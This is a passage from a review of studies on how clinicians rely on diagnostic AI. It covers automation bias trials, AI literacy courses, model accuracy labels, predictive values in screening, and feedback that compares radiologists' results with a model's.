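A lower score does not by itself establish automation bias, because the physicians who received wrong advice on three cases also lacked the correct advice that the other group had on those cases. A physician who completely ignored a flawed recommendation but could not work out the diagnosis unaided would still score lower than a colleague who had been given the correct answer. The trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), nevertheless treats a larger gap between the groups as a sign of stronger automation bias.

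The first trial gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. If the whole loss in the second trial came from the three flawed cases, the loss on those cases was twice the average over all six:

| Outcome | Gain from having GPT-4o (first trial) | Loss on each flawed case (second trial, estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 27.5 points | 28 points |
| Correct final diagnosis | 34.3 points | 37 points |

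The losses are about as large as the benefit of having GPT-4o, so the flawed advice may have been little worse than no advice. This comparison is approximate. Physicians with error-free advice in the second trial scored over 13 points higher than those with GPT-4o in the first, so the trials evidently differed in their cases, physicians or method of delivering advice. Some physicians may also have abandoned a correct diagnosis for a planted one. Researchers could check this by recording first answers, adding a group without GPT-4o, or counting how often physicians repeated the planted diagnosis.

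Even if the result is automation bias, it doesn't show that training failed. All 44 physicians had taken the course, so we can't tell whether they would have lost more than 14 points without it. The result does show that 20 hours of AI literacy training doesn't make wrong advice harmless. A third trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also enrolled only trained physicians and tested cues about the accuracy of the advice.

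### A 90-minute course for general practitioners and internists

Few hospitals can spare their physicians for 20 hours of training. Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners*, tested 326 physicians from 39 countries before and after a 90-minute online course. The course covered AI in diagnosis and treatment, ethics, privacy and the use of a chatbot in clinical reasoning. It taught physicians to examine the chatbot's answers and reasoning before accepting them.

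The tests had 23 or 25 multiple-choice questions on diagnosis, treatment and patient counselling. Half of the physicians took one set before the course and the other afterwards, and the rest took them in the opposite order. This kept physicians from reusing remembered answers and balanced out any difference in difficulty between the sets.

The average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the share of physicians who reached the 80% pass mark rose from 6.4% to 58.6%. But the physicians could use GPT-4 only in the second test, so the improvement combines the effect of the course with the effect of having GPT-4, plus any benefit of having taken a similar test before.

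Qunaibi and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't isolate the effect of the course. They still think it unlikely that GPT-4 alone produced the gain, and cite Goh and colleagues' trial, in which physicians without training hardly benefited. But that trial used open-ended cases and graded the physicians' reasoning, while Qunaibi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. They chose GPT-4 because related models do well on medical exam questions. A physician who learned nothing from the course and copied GPT-4's answers might have improved just as much.

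The researchers left out an untrained comparison group because they expected physicians to lose interest without a course as a reward. A waiting list would have avoided this problem by having half of the physicians take the second test with GPT-4 before the course and the other half after it. Everyone would have received the training, and the difference between the halves on the second test would have measured its effect.

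Only 19.6% of the 1,665 eligible people who signed up completed the course and both tests. Those who finished were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most physicians.

After the course and the second test, the share of physicians who believed that AI is accurate more than 80% of the time nearly tripled. Physicians also became more willing to use it with patients. They may have doubted AI too much before, or they may have started to trust it too much. It is impossible to tell which from the scores, because they count physicians' correct answers, not how often physicians accepted GPT-4's correct answers or rejected its wrong ones.

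Physicians spent more time per correct answer in the second test, which Qunaibi and colleagues interpret as a possible sign of more careful checking. Some of the extra time may also have gone to typing questions into an unfamiliar chatbot, since nearly two-thirds of the participants had rarely or never used AI in their clinical work.

### A lecture and a practice case for medical students

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring reliance, because it recorded each participant's answer before and after using AI. The 185 participants were second-year medical students who had not yet begun clinical training. After a lecture on the capabilities and limitations of AI, each student ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again.

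Rankings became more accurate for 65 students, became less accurate for 26, and were equally accurate for 94. Students who had done worst on the first ranking improved most, as one would expect, since they had the most room to improve.

The students also rated how much the AI had influenced their reasoning. Those who improved and those who got worse both gave higher ratings than those whose accuracy stayed the same. The students seem to have noticed when the chatbot changed their minds without knowing whether the change was an improvement. Hayden and colleagues consider this consistent with automation bias.

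The students' lack of clinical knowledge may explain much of this, since they had little to check the chatbot against. The analysis included no group that skipped the lecture, so nobody knows whether more than 26 students would have got worse without it. RAIR and RSR can't be calculated from the counts, because they require a record of whether the chatbot's advice to each student was right.

Hayden and colleagues recommend combining coursework and practice cases with a discussion led by teaching staff. The students' own ratings did not show whether the chatbot had moved them toward the correct diagnosis. In a discussion, they could check this while they still remembered why they had changed their minds.

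### Learning one tool from example cases

Chatbot courses have to be general because physicians can ask a chatbot almost anything. An image classifier does one job, so its makers can show radiologists what its output looks like on typical cases. For example, the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment saw the tool's accuracy figures and example cases, watched a video demonstration, and answered comprehension questions.

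The AI's effect still varied widely among 140 of these radiologists, from reducing average error by 1.4 points to increasing it by 1.3 points on a 100-point scale. When the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the expert panel's, seeing it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. In the rare readings where the estimate was more than 80 points off, seeing it increased their error by 17 points. The radiologists had evidently not learned from the example cases to recognise even very large AI mistakes reliably.

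Qunaibi and colleagues suggest that more structured training might have given these radiologists more consistent benefits. They also note that previous familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who benefited. This is some evidence that exposure alone is not enough, though radiologists may learn little about one tool from using another. All the radiologists received the introduction, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

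How clinicians study the examples may matter more than how many they see. To stop treating the AI's score as an independent opinion, radiologists would have to know what score it usually gives to images that look equally suspicious to them. A gallery of scans labeled with scores doesn't teach this very well. Radiologists would learn more by estimating the probability of disease in each scan before seeing the AI's estimate and the correct answer, and repeating this until they noticed where their estimates tend to differ from the AI's.

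#### When every example is correct

A 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows a risk of familiarising clinicians with AI. Radiologists assigned each mammogram to a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide on the next step. The first ten AI suggestions were correct, and RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* describes them as a training set. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong, and these misled even very experienced radiologists.

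The ten examples misled the radiologists about the tool's accuracy. An AI that is right 70% of the time, as this one was in the later cases, would get ten random cases in a row right less than 3% of the time, so the radiologists had good reason to believe it was more accurate than that.

Dratsch and colleagues arranged the ten correct cases deliberately, but a random selection can easily have the same effect. If a tool is wrong in 5% of cases, ten randomly chosen examples will include no errors about 60% of the time. Fifty examples will include two or three errors on average, but none about 8% of the time. Missed cancers are even harder to show in screening, because 50 consecutive mammograms would probably contain no cancer for the AI to miss.

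It is uncertain whether the correct examples caused the later deference, because all the radiologists saw them and no comparison group saw errors in the first ten cases. According to RSNA, Dratsch proposes several safeguards, including teaching users how the system reasons and showing them its confidence, but the experiment didn't test any of them.

### Practising on the tool's errors

Training can instead include practice cases in which the AI fails. Bahner and colleagues did this outside medicine in 2008, exposing trainees to failures of an automated system. By contrast, the radiologists in Dratsch's study saw no wrong suggestions until the researchers were already measuring their accuracy.

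The approach may not transfer easily to diagnosis. Trainees who can check an automated warning against an instrument can easily recognise a failure and learn to look at the instrument. Radiologists who doubt an AI often have only the image it has already analysed. Learning that the AI sometimes misses tumours helps them only if they can also learn where it tends to miss them, or are prepared to search every image as thoroughly as they would without the AI.

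Clinicians are unlikely to get this practice from routine work, because missed cancers are so rare in screening that a radiologist could use a mammography AI for months before it misses one. Even then, the radiologist might not find out, because a cancer that both missed may be discovered only much later. Teachers therefore have to collect failures from past cases with known outcomes, which could supply the annotated examples that Roser and colleagues propose.

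Practising on a collection of failures makes the tool look less reliable than it is, the opposite of the impression given by Dratsch's ten cases. If 30% of the practice cases contain wrong advice but the tool errs in only 5% of real ones, clinicians may become far too sceptical. Trainers should tell them the real error rate and focus the practice on how wrong advice differs from correct advice. For example, endoscopists could practise judging the AI's advice by how steady its mark is, as the Barrett's trial suggests, provided that this cue also holds for new patients.

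Practising only on the AI's mistakes would not address endoscopists' tendency to keep a wrong diagnosis against correct advice, and might make it worse. A better practice set would also include cases that endoscopists commonly get wrong and the AI gets right, so that they see the errors that result from overruling it.

### Comparing trained with untrained clinicians

None of these studies randomly assigned clinicians to training or no training. A trial that did would also have to include both correct and incorrect AI advice and record each clinician's answer to a case before they saw the advice.

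Such a trial would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in RSR from 65% to 80%, it would need about 140 decisions per group in which the clinician was initially right and the AI was wrong. Only 14% of cases in the earlier worked example meet this condition, so each group would have to read about 1,000 cases. Deliberately giving wrong advice in half of the cases would reduce this to about 400, but it would leave fewer cases in which the clinician is initially wrong and the AI is right, which are needed to measure RAIR. Both totals would need to be higher in practice because decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar. In the second Pakistani trial, the group with planted errors received only 66 flawed recommendations in total.

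A planned Chinese trial is meant to test whether direct access to a language model and training in its use improve clinical decisions compared with conventional resources. Tundra Space's *Large Language Model Assistance for Clinical Decision-Making Among Rural Physicians* lists it as a randomised trial of 240 rural physicians, sponsored by Peking University Third Hospital. In July 2026 the trial had not begun recruiting, and its planned completion date was September.

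The training is brief, but more specific than a general warning that AI can be wrong. It covers prompting, verifying the model's answers, medication safety, signs that a patient needs referral, and high-risk situations in which physicians should not rely on the model. If only some of the physicians using the model receive this training, the trial could measure what the training adds.

The trial's main aim is to assess overall decision-making, which would not distinguish better judgment from greater willingness to follow the model. However, in one of the listed interventions, physicians submit their answers and then spend 30 minutes revising them with DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese language model. If the researchers record whether the model's advice was right in each case, they could calculate RAIR and RSR for these physicians. To attribute a difference in those rates to training, they would need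 to have randomised physicians within this part of the trial to receive training or not.

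## Telling clinicians how accurate the model is

Giving clinicians a tool's track record takes much less time than training them in a course. A hospital can list the tool's accuracy on past cases, how it compares with human readers and which cases it handles badly, either on a single page or beside the output. This is meant to correct the beliefs about the tool that clinicians start with. If a tool is right nine times out of ten, a radiologist who thinks it is right half the time will reject too much good advice, and one who thinks it is never wrong will accept too much bad advice.

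Clinicians act on their beliefs about a model's accuracy even when no one has given them figures. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024), clinicians were likely to follow a model's estimates even before they learned how its developers had trained and validated it. Clinicians therefore need to see the accuracy figures before they see the model's advice.

Some clinicians ask for accuracy figures. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* reports interviews with doctors who used an AI to triage chest X-rays. One wanted to know the tool's sensitivity and specificity and what it had been compared against, as with any other test. Another remembered from a briefing that the sensitivity was "quite high", and felt reassured that an X-ray was "most likely to be normal when it's reported normal". That may well be right, but sensitivity alone doesn't establish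 it. If few patients are ill, nearly all normal reports will be correct even when the tool is mediocre.

### Model facts labels

In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label for clinicians who use a machine learning model in their decisions. The label is meant to explain how and when to use the model's output, and how and when not to.

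A related format is the model card, a short document that gives a model's intended uses, its limitations and its test results under various conditions. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* calls for mandatory documentation similar to the leaflet in a box of medicine, but notes that model cards are not yet widely used.

Clinicians can easily apply some of the information on such a label. A paediatrician who reads that nobody has tested the tool on children, for example, knows not to use it. The accuracy figures are harder to apply because what they imply about a particular patient depends on how common the disease is.

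### The same tool in a reader study and in screening

Researchers often enrich reader studies with diseased cases so they don't need thousands of scans. For instance, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a breast imaging study in which half the cases were malignant. Suppose an AI has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The table compares its results on 10,000 cases from an enriched study, in which 40% of patients have the disease, with its results on 10,000 from a screening programme, in which 0.6% do.

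| | Enriched study (40% diseased) | Screening (0.6% diseased) |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients | 4,000 | 60 |
| Correct positive calls | 3,600 | 54 |
| False positive calls | 300 | 497 |
| Correct negative calls | 5,700 | 9,443 |
| Missed disease | 400 | 6 |
| Overall accuracy | 93% | 95% |
| Chance that a positive call is right | 92% | 10% |
| Chance that a negative call is wrong | 1 in 15 | about 1 in 1,600 |

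The AI is equally good at its job in both settings, and its overall accuracy is even slightly higher in screening. But a positive call that was almost certainly right in the study is almost certainly wrong in the clinic, because there are now so many healthy people to flag by mistake. In general:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

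Overall accuracy is the least informative figure for this screening programme, because a model that classified every woman as cancer-free would be 99.4% accurate and would find no cancers.

A radiologist can be right to reject most of the AI's prompts in screening. Of the 551 prompts, 497 were false, so a radiologist who judged every prompt correctly would dismiss 90% of them. An administrator who saw only that figure might conclude that the radiologist was ignoring the tool. To detect under-reliance, the administrator would need to know how many of the 54 correctly flagged cancers the radiologist dismissed.

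A flag still deserves a careful second look, since cancer is about 16 times as common among flagged women as among all women screened. But a radiologist who has dismissed dozens of false flags in a row may stop looking carefully at the next one. Telling radiologists that 10% of flagged women have cancer might help by making clear that a long run of false flags is normal and that a later flag will eventually be a real cancer.

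### Which figures answer the clinician's question

A clinician looking at a positive call wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, which is 100% minus the positive predictive value. For a negative call, that likelihood is 100% minus the negative predictive value, the share of negative calls that are correct. Sensitivity and specificity instead measure how often the tool is right about patients already known to have the condition (sensitivity) or not to have it (specificity).

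The two kinds of figure are easy to confuse. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people, including physicians, gave a test's sensitivity when asked for its positive predictive value. This is a form of base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something is. One proposed remedy is to use counts instead of percentages. A label in the screening clinic could read, "About 10 out of every 100 flags turn out to be cancer."

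Labels such as "high confidence" cannot replace accuracy figures. In a study of lung nodules on CT scans, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, displayed a predictive value with each of the AI's calls. For malignant calls, the positive predictive value was 25% at low confidence and 38% at high confidence, so even a high-confidence call was more likely to be wrong than right. For benign calls, the negative predictive value ranged from 94% to over 99%.

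#### When the clinician already disagrees

A positive predictive value averages over all of the tool's positive calls, including those on patients whom the clinician would have called positive anyway. The tool's advice matters most when the clinician disagrees with it, and its accuracy in those cases can be far from the average.

Suppose that radiologists working alone catch 80% of cancers and correctly pass 90% of women without cancer, and that their errors are independent of the AI's. In the screening programme, they would pass 12 women with cancer and 8,946 without it. The AI would flag about 11 of the 12 and 447 of the others. If the AI flags a mammogram that the radiologist read as normal, the chance of cancer is 2.4%, not 10%. In the enriched study, the equivalent figure is 73%, not 92%. Real errors are not independent, which could move these numbers either way. To get the right figure,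 a hospital has to count the cases where its own radiologists and the AI disagreed.

The difference affects how to interpret a European screening trial of 54,991 women, in which radiologists held a consensus discussion about each flagged mammogram before deciding whether to recall the woman. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports that they recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by radiologists but only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI. The recall rate was 57.2% when two radiologists had flagged the same mammogram. The researchers believe that radiologists relied less on the AI than on a colleague, and AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that too few of the women flagged by the AI may be recalled as a result.

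The recall rates alone do not show whether the radiologists relied too little on the AI or used good judgment, because we would also need to know how many of the women they did not recall had cancer. If 10% of the women flagged by the AI had cancer, recalling 4.6% would have missed more than half of those cancers. If only 2.4% had cancer, the radiologists could have recalled all of them and still rejected 95% of the AI's flags.

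#### Why the figures must be local

Predictive values from a reader study don't apply to a screening clinic, and those from one clinic may not apply to another. A breast clinic that sees women with lumps has far more cancers per hundred patients than a screening programme, so the same flag is more likely to indicate cancer there.

A hospital could estimate the tool's positive predictive value from the manufacturer's sensitivity and specificity and its own disease rate, but this works only if the tool performs as well on the hospital's patients and scanners as it did in the manufacturer's tests. When disease is rare, a small difference in specificity can greatly change the positive predictive value. If the specificity in the screening example were 90% instead of 95%, the positive predictive value would fall from 10% to 5%.

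Measuring the predictive values directly is safer. Ten thousand screening mammograms would produce about 550 flags, enough to estimate a positive predictive value of 10% to within about 2.5 percentage points. The hospital would have to follow up the women whose flags its radiologists dismissed, since some would have cancer. Sensitivity is harder to estimate precisely, because the same 10,000 mammograms would include only about 60 cancers, giving a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points. Small hospitals would have to pool their data to get samples this large.

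A displayed figure can easily fail to match the cases at hand, as the lung nodule study shows. Ewals and colleagues rescaled the AI's output to allow for a different share of malignant cases, and the positive predictive values never exceeded 38%, even though all of the scans came from patients with lung cancer. The figures applied to individual nodules, so they were not strictly wrong, but a radiologist who used them to judge a patient's risk would have been much too sceptical.

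#### Comparisons with human readers

A label may also compare the tool with human readers to help clinicians decide whose judgment to prefer. Digital Health Insights' *Does AI matter if human clinicians ignore it?* (2023) reports that CheXpert, the chest X-ray classifier in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, had outperformed two out of three radiologists in earlier studies. In the experiment itself, its ranking depended on who set the correct answers, so an honest label could place it above or below most radiologists.

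Radiologists can't tell from a general label, even one based on a reliable comparison, whether they are among the minority who are better than the tool. Individual performance reports can help. Clinicians who know that a tool is good may still use it poorly. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists knew CheXpert's accuracy but gave its output too little weight.

### Known weak spots

A single accuracy figure is the same for every patient, so it doesn't help clinicians tell the tool's good advice from its bad advice. Separate figures for positive and negative results are more useful because clinicians can weigh the two differently. A list of the kinds of cases in which the tool tends to fail is even more useful.

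Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree about 100 lung nodules. Fifty lie in open lung, where the AI is right about 40, and 50 lie against a blood vessel, where it is right about only 15. A radiologist who knows only that the AI is right in 55% of disagreements does best by always following it, which gets 55 nodules right. A radiologist who also knows that the AI is usually wrong near vessels can follow it in open lung and overrule it near vessels, which gets 75 right. The second radiologist's RAIR is 73% and RSR is 78%, which add up to 151%.

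In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists who had used chest X-ray AI daily for four years, along with 10 AI experts. One radiologist said that she and her colleagues had learned what the AI often gets wrong and "check those again". A good label could give new users some of that knowledge on their first day.

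Ewals and colleagues gave 20 Dutch radiologists and trainees a tutorial on the AI's strengths and pitfalls before they read seven CT scans. The tutorial used three example scans to show obvious cancers, false alarms and missed nodules. Half the participants also answered questions about what the AI could do and got feedback on their answers.

Participants' average score on an 11-question test about the AI rose from 5.7 to 8.6, but their trust in it did not change significantly. The two versions of the tutorial did not differ significantly in how often participants changed their assessments, and every group received a tutorial, so the study can't show whether the extra knowledge affected reliance.

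The participants were also reluctant to change their follow-up advice. They revised it in 12 of 140 assessments, correcting seven mistakes and introducing one. In another 39, the advice was wrong at the start and still wrong at the end. The AI didn't recommend a follow-up plan, so these 39 cases can't simply be counted as rejections of its advice.

#### Two tools with the same accuracy

An experiment by von Felten and colleagues shows that an accuracy figure can leave out a lot. The participants were 46 members of the public in the UK, not clinicians. They read each fictitious patient's symptoms and chose between a cold, influenza and dengue fever, then saw an AI's diagnosis and could change their answer.

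Each participant worked with two AI models, one trained on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases and the other on an imbalanced set that was mostly dengue. The imbalanced model was 95.0% accurate on its own training data but only 73.2% accurate on new cases split evenly between the diseases. The balanced model was 82.8% accurate on its training data and 81.9% accurate on the new cases. A label that quoted training accuracy would have made the worse model look much better than the other one.

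For the experiment, the researchers chose 30 correct and 30 incorrect diagnoses from each model, so both were right exactly half of the time. Participants nevertheless treated them very differently:

| Model | RAIR | RSR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 55% | 58% | 113% |
| Unbalanced | 12% | 75% | 87% |

With the balanced model, participants could tell good advice from bad slightly better than chance. With the unbalanced model, they did worse than if they had switched answers at random, because they accepted only 12% of the advice that would have corrected them but gave up 25% of their correct answers when the advice was wrong. Both models were 50% accurate, so a label giving only their accuracy would not have shown this difference.

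von Felten and colleagues suggest that some participants noticed the unbalanced model's bias and stopped listening to it. The choice of cases may also have contributed. The instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe, but it was common in the cases, especially those from the unbalanced model. Participants who took the instructions seriously had good reason to doubt a diagnosis of dengue, and the experiment counted this as a mistake whenever the diagnosis was correct. They faced the same problem as a screening radiologist in an enriched reader study, where the usual sense of how rare a disease is leads to wrong answers.

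Over repeated cases, the unbalanced model also made participants more likely to choose dengue even before they saw its advice. No one had told them about the imbalance, so the experiment does not show whether a warning would have helped.

### Experiments on disclosure

Few experiments have randomly assigned clinicians to see or not see a diagnostic AI's accuracy. In *Are GP Residents Taking Prior Information on AI Accuracy into Account*, Schulz, Zwaan and colleagues designed one of the most direct tests, a randomised experiment on whether trainee general practitioners use this information when an AI helps them diagnose skin disease. If disclosure works as intended, trainees should defer more to a tool with a better record. They might adjust to the tool's overall accuracy in this way and still be unable to tell which of its answers were wrong.

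*When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 420 US family and internal medicine physicians about an imaginary tool called MedAssist. Each physician read about a patient who might need either an antidepressant or a referral for an ADHD assessment. The researchers randomly varied which decision physicians faced, how much they were told about the tool, and whether the tool recommended treatment.

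Physicians who received more information were not significantly more confident in their decisions than those who received less, and they did not rate MedAssist as significantly more effective. Their willingness to use it and their clinical decisions did not differ measurably either. Previous experience with AI was associated with ratings about 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale for how much MedAssist had improved their confidence and the patient's care. Kim and colleagues suggest that physicians may already have so much information to deal with that a little more has no immediate effect.

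This result is evidence against the idea that information alone makes physicians more favourable to AI, but it provides little evidence about calibration. The physicians rated a fictional tool in a survey, so nobody could check whether they accepted good advice or rejected bad advice. The study also varied how much information they received about the tool, not whether its record was good or poor. Accurate figures should raise confidence in some tools and lower it in others, so a change in average confidence does not show whether calibration improved.

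#### Accuracy figures on every case

In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked 121 US physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose strep throat from photographs and symptoms. For their last four cases, all participants received an AI's diagnosis. One group of 39 also saw the AI's sensitivity, specificity and predictive values beside those of the rapid strep test, which clinicians already know. Of the other two groups, one saw the features behind the AI's diagnosis and the other saw photographs of similar cases.

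The AI's diagnoses were always correct, although the participants didn't know this. Those who saw the accuracy figures on every case agreed with the AI 69% of the time, so they rejected a correct diagnosis in almost a third of cases. Agreement was 63% in the group that saw features and 76% in the group that saw similar cases, but neither difference from the accuracy group was statistically significant.

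Participants also reported slightly less trust in the AI than in the Centor score, a familiar checklist they had used for the first four cases, and ordered more confirmatory tests for patients without strep. Because no group saw the AI's diagnosis alone, the accuracy figures may have reduced under-reliance, increased it or had no effect. The experiment could not detect over-reliance because the AI's advice was never wrong.

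#### A benchmark score combined with a warning signal

The trial of cues mentioned earlier, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, did include wrong advice. Seventy-two Pakistani physicians trained in AI worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on three language models' confidence in the recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

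The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show what the accuracy figure contributed. The traffic light is the more likely cause, because it could differ between correct and flawed recommendations while the accuracy figure stayed the same. The figure was also a poor guide to these cases, half of which contained deliberate errors. A trial could separate the effects by assigning physicians to four groups that see neither cue, only the accuracy figure, only the traffic light, or both.

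#### A strong model and a weak one

RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* describes a South Korean study led by Taehee Lee and published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases alone and then with one of two randomly assigned language models. One model was right in 76% of cases and the other in 27%. Both gave reasons for their answers.

Neither RT Medical nor AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* mentions readers being told which model they had, so the study can't be treated as a test of disclosure. When the model's reasons were better written, readers had 21% lower odds of rejecting a correct suggestion but 71% higher odds of accepting a wrong one. In one case, the model mistook a benign-sounding tumour of the chest lining for a synovial sarcoma and argued well for that diagnosis, and four of five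 readers accepted it. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions.

Accuracy figures would probably be most useful when an inaccurate model can produce persuasive arguments. A clinician who knows that a model is right only about a quarter of the time has good reason to doubt even a convincing argument from it.

The accuracy figure would have to describe the whole set-up, not just the model. GPT-5, the stronger model, worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, while GPT-4o, the weaker one, had to interpret the images itself. AuntMinnie credits the descriptions with raising accuracy from 27% to 76%, but the models differed too, so we can't tell from the study how much each contributed. The 76% was measured with descriptions, so a hospital couldn't use it to tell doctors how accurate GPT-5 is when they upload a scan without one.

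## Showing clinicians their own results beside the model's

Radiologists can learn from performance feedback whether they are better or worse than the model, which they can't learn from an accuracy label. There is some reason to expect this to help. Ma, Shi and Wang (2024) found in *Are You Really Sure?* that bringing people's confidence in their own judgment closer to their real accuracy improved their decisions with an AI and made some aspects of their reliance more rational.

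Clinicians can get feedback after each case or as a summary of many. A radiologist who learns the biopsy result while the scan is still on the screen can look again and see what misled them or the AI. After enough cases, they may notice that the AI's marks are unreliable in one part of an organ and discount them there. Case-by-case feedback could therefore raise both RAIR and RSR. But one memorable miss by the AI could also put a radiologist off a good tool. Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err, even when avoiding them is a mistake.

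A summary of many cases is less affected by chance than feedback on a single case. If a radiologist was right on 80% of 300 scans and the AI on 85%, the radiologist should probably defer more often. But these totals, like the accuracy figure on a model's label, don't show when to defer. A summary is more useful if it separates types of case or covers only the disagreements. Radiologists who learn that they were right in only a third of the cases where they overruled the AI have a good reason to hesitate before overruling it again.

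### Eight radiologists and a page of results

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, tested summary feedback on eight practising radiologists from the United States, Turkey and Italy. The radiologists judged from MRI scans whether patients had clinically significant prostate cancer, a task on which even experienced radiologists often disagree. Tissue samples had established the correct answer for every test case. The AI, which the researchers had trained, gave a yes-or-no prediction and outlined any suspected cancer on the scan.

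In the first round, each radiologist read 75 scans, 23 of which showed cancer. For each scan, they recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's prediction and then gave a final answer. Their initial diagnoses were right in 63.2% of readings and their final answers in 66.2%. The AI alone was right in 69.3%.

The radiologists disagreed with the AI in 181 of 600 readings and switched to its answer in 37, a deference rate of 20.4%. The paper's counts give a RAIR of 27% (29 of 109) and an RSR of 89% (64 of 72). These add up to 116%, compared with 107% for the Barrett's endoscopists, so the radiologists had some ability to pick out good advice. Their main problem was under-reliance, as they kept a wrong diagnosis in 80 readings where the AI had the right one.

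At least 30 days later, the same radiologists saw a page of their own results. It showed their accuracy, sensitivity and specificity before and after they saw the AI's predictions, and the same measures for the AI alone. It also showed how often they had disagreed with the AI, how often they had changed their minds, and how many of those changes were correct. They had to answer a question about the figures before continuing. They then read 100 scans, 50 from the first round and 50 new ones, with the AI's prediction visible from the start.

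Their accuracy with the AI was higher in this round, at 69.6%, but the AI's own accuracy had also risen, to 76.0%. The new scans were evidently easier. Subtracting the shared scans from the totals shows that the AI was right on 82% of the new ones and the radiologists on 74.5%. The 50 shared scans give a fairer comparison:

| Results on the 50 shared scans | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
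|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone, first round | 62.5% | 81.2% | 53.7% |
| Radiologists with AI, first round | 65.7% | 85.9% | 56.2% |
| Radiologists with AI, second round | 64.7% | 87.5% | 54.0% |
| AI alone | 70.0% | 93.8% | 58.8% |

No measure changed significantly between the two assisted rounds. In the second round, the radiologists caught two more cancers in 128 readings and raised six more false alarms in 272.

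The radiologists' final answers matched the AI's in 75.5% of readings in the first round and 78.4% in the second. Chen and colleagues interpret the increase as greater willingness to follow the AI. But half of the scans were different in the second round, and radiologists will agree more often with a more accurate AI even if they pay no more attention to it. When the radiologists overruled the AI in the second round, they were right in 61 of 173 readings (35%).

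### What the radiologists could learn from the page

The AI diagnosed 52 of the 75 scans correctly, and the average radiologist about 47. The difference is five scans, or six percentage points, but one reader's accuracy over 75 scans has a margin of error of about 11 points.

Comparing a radiologist with the AI on the same scans still leaves uncertainty about which is better, because only the scans they disagree on distinguish them, and a typical radiologist had about 23 of those. If the two were equally good, the AI would still get at least five more scans right than the radiologist about one time in five, so radiologists who didn't change how they worked after seeing the page were not necessarily being stubborn.

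The radiologists also saw quite different results from one another. Their unaided scores ranged from 43 to 52 in the paper's counts for individual readers, so one radiologist had tied with the AI. One of the two lowest scorers had switched to the AI's answer six times and been right every time, which strongly suggested deferring more. In the second round, this radiologist still overruled the AI on 27 of 100 scans and was right on only six of those 27. The radiologist who had tied with the AI moved furthest towards it, from disagreeing on a third of scans to a fifth. We would expect the opposite pattern if the results page had been the main influence, but a comparison of eight people reading partly different scans isn't conclusive.

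The page gave the outcomes when the radiologists switched their answer, but apparently not when they disagreed with the model and kept it. In the 144 readings where they kept their answer, they were right only 64 times (44%). This figure was more relevant to their under-reliance than the number of successful switches, and two of the radiologists had switched only twice each.

The summary also couldn't show the radiologists where the AI went wrong. In the exit surveys, they criticised its performance in the transition zone, an inner part of the prostate. With separate results for that zone, they could have judged whether to overrule the AI more often there and less often elsewhere.

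The clinicians' opinion of the AI did not improve after they saw their own results beside the model's. On a five-point scale, their average rating of its accuracy fell from 2.4 after the first round to 2.1 after the second, and their trust fell from 3 to 2.5, even though the AI had done at least as well as each of them in the first round. They may have doubted the results, or given more weight to mistakes they could see on the scans.

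#### Why the null result is weak evidence

The feedback and the reading order changed at the same time, so a benefit from one could have cancelled out harm from the other. No control group read the second set without seeing the page. The radiologists might have got better or worse between the rounds for other reasons, such as practice or fatigue.

The study was also too small to detect a moderate benefit. On the shared scans, radiologists who copied the AI every time would have scored only 4.3 points higher than they did with its help in the first round. If a fifth of the 400 readings switched between right and wrong between rounds, the margin of error for the difference would be about 4.4 points, even if all the readings were independent. So the study might have missed the effect of feedback that persuaded everyone to follow the AI completely. The results do make it unlikely that one page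 of figures greatly changed the radiologists' judgment.

#### Combining the eight diagnoses

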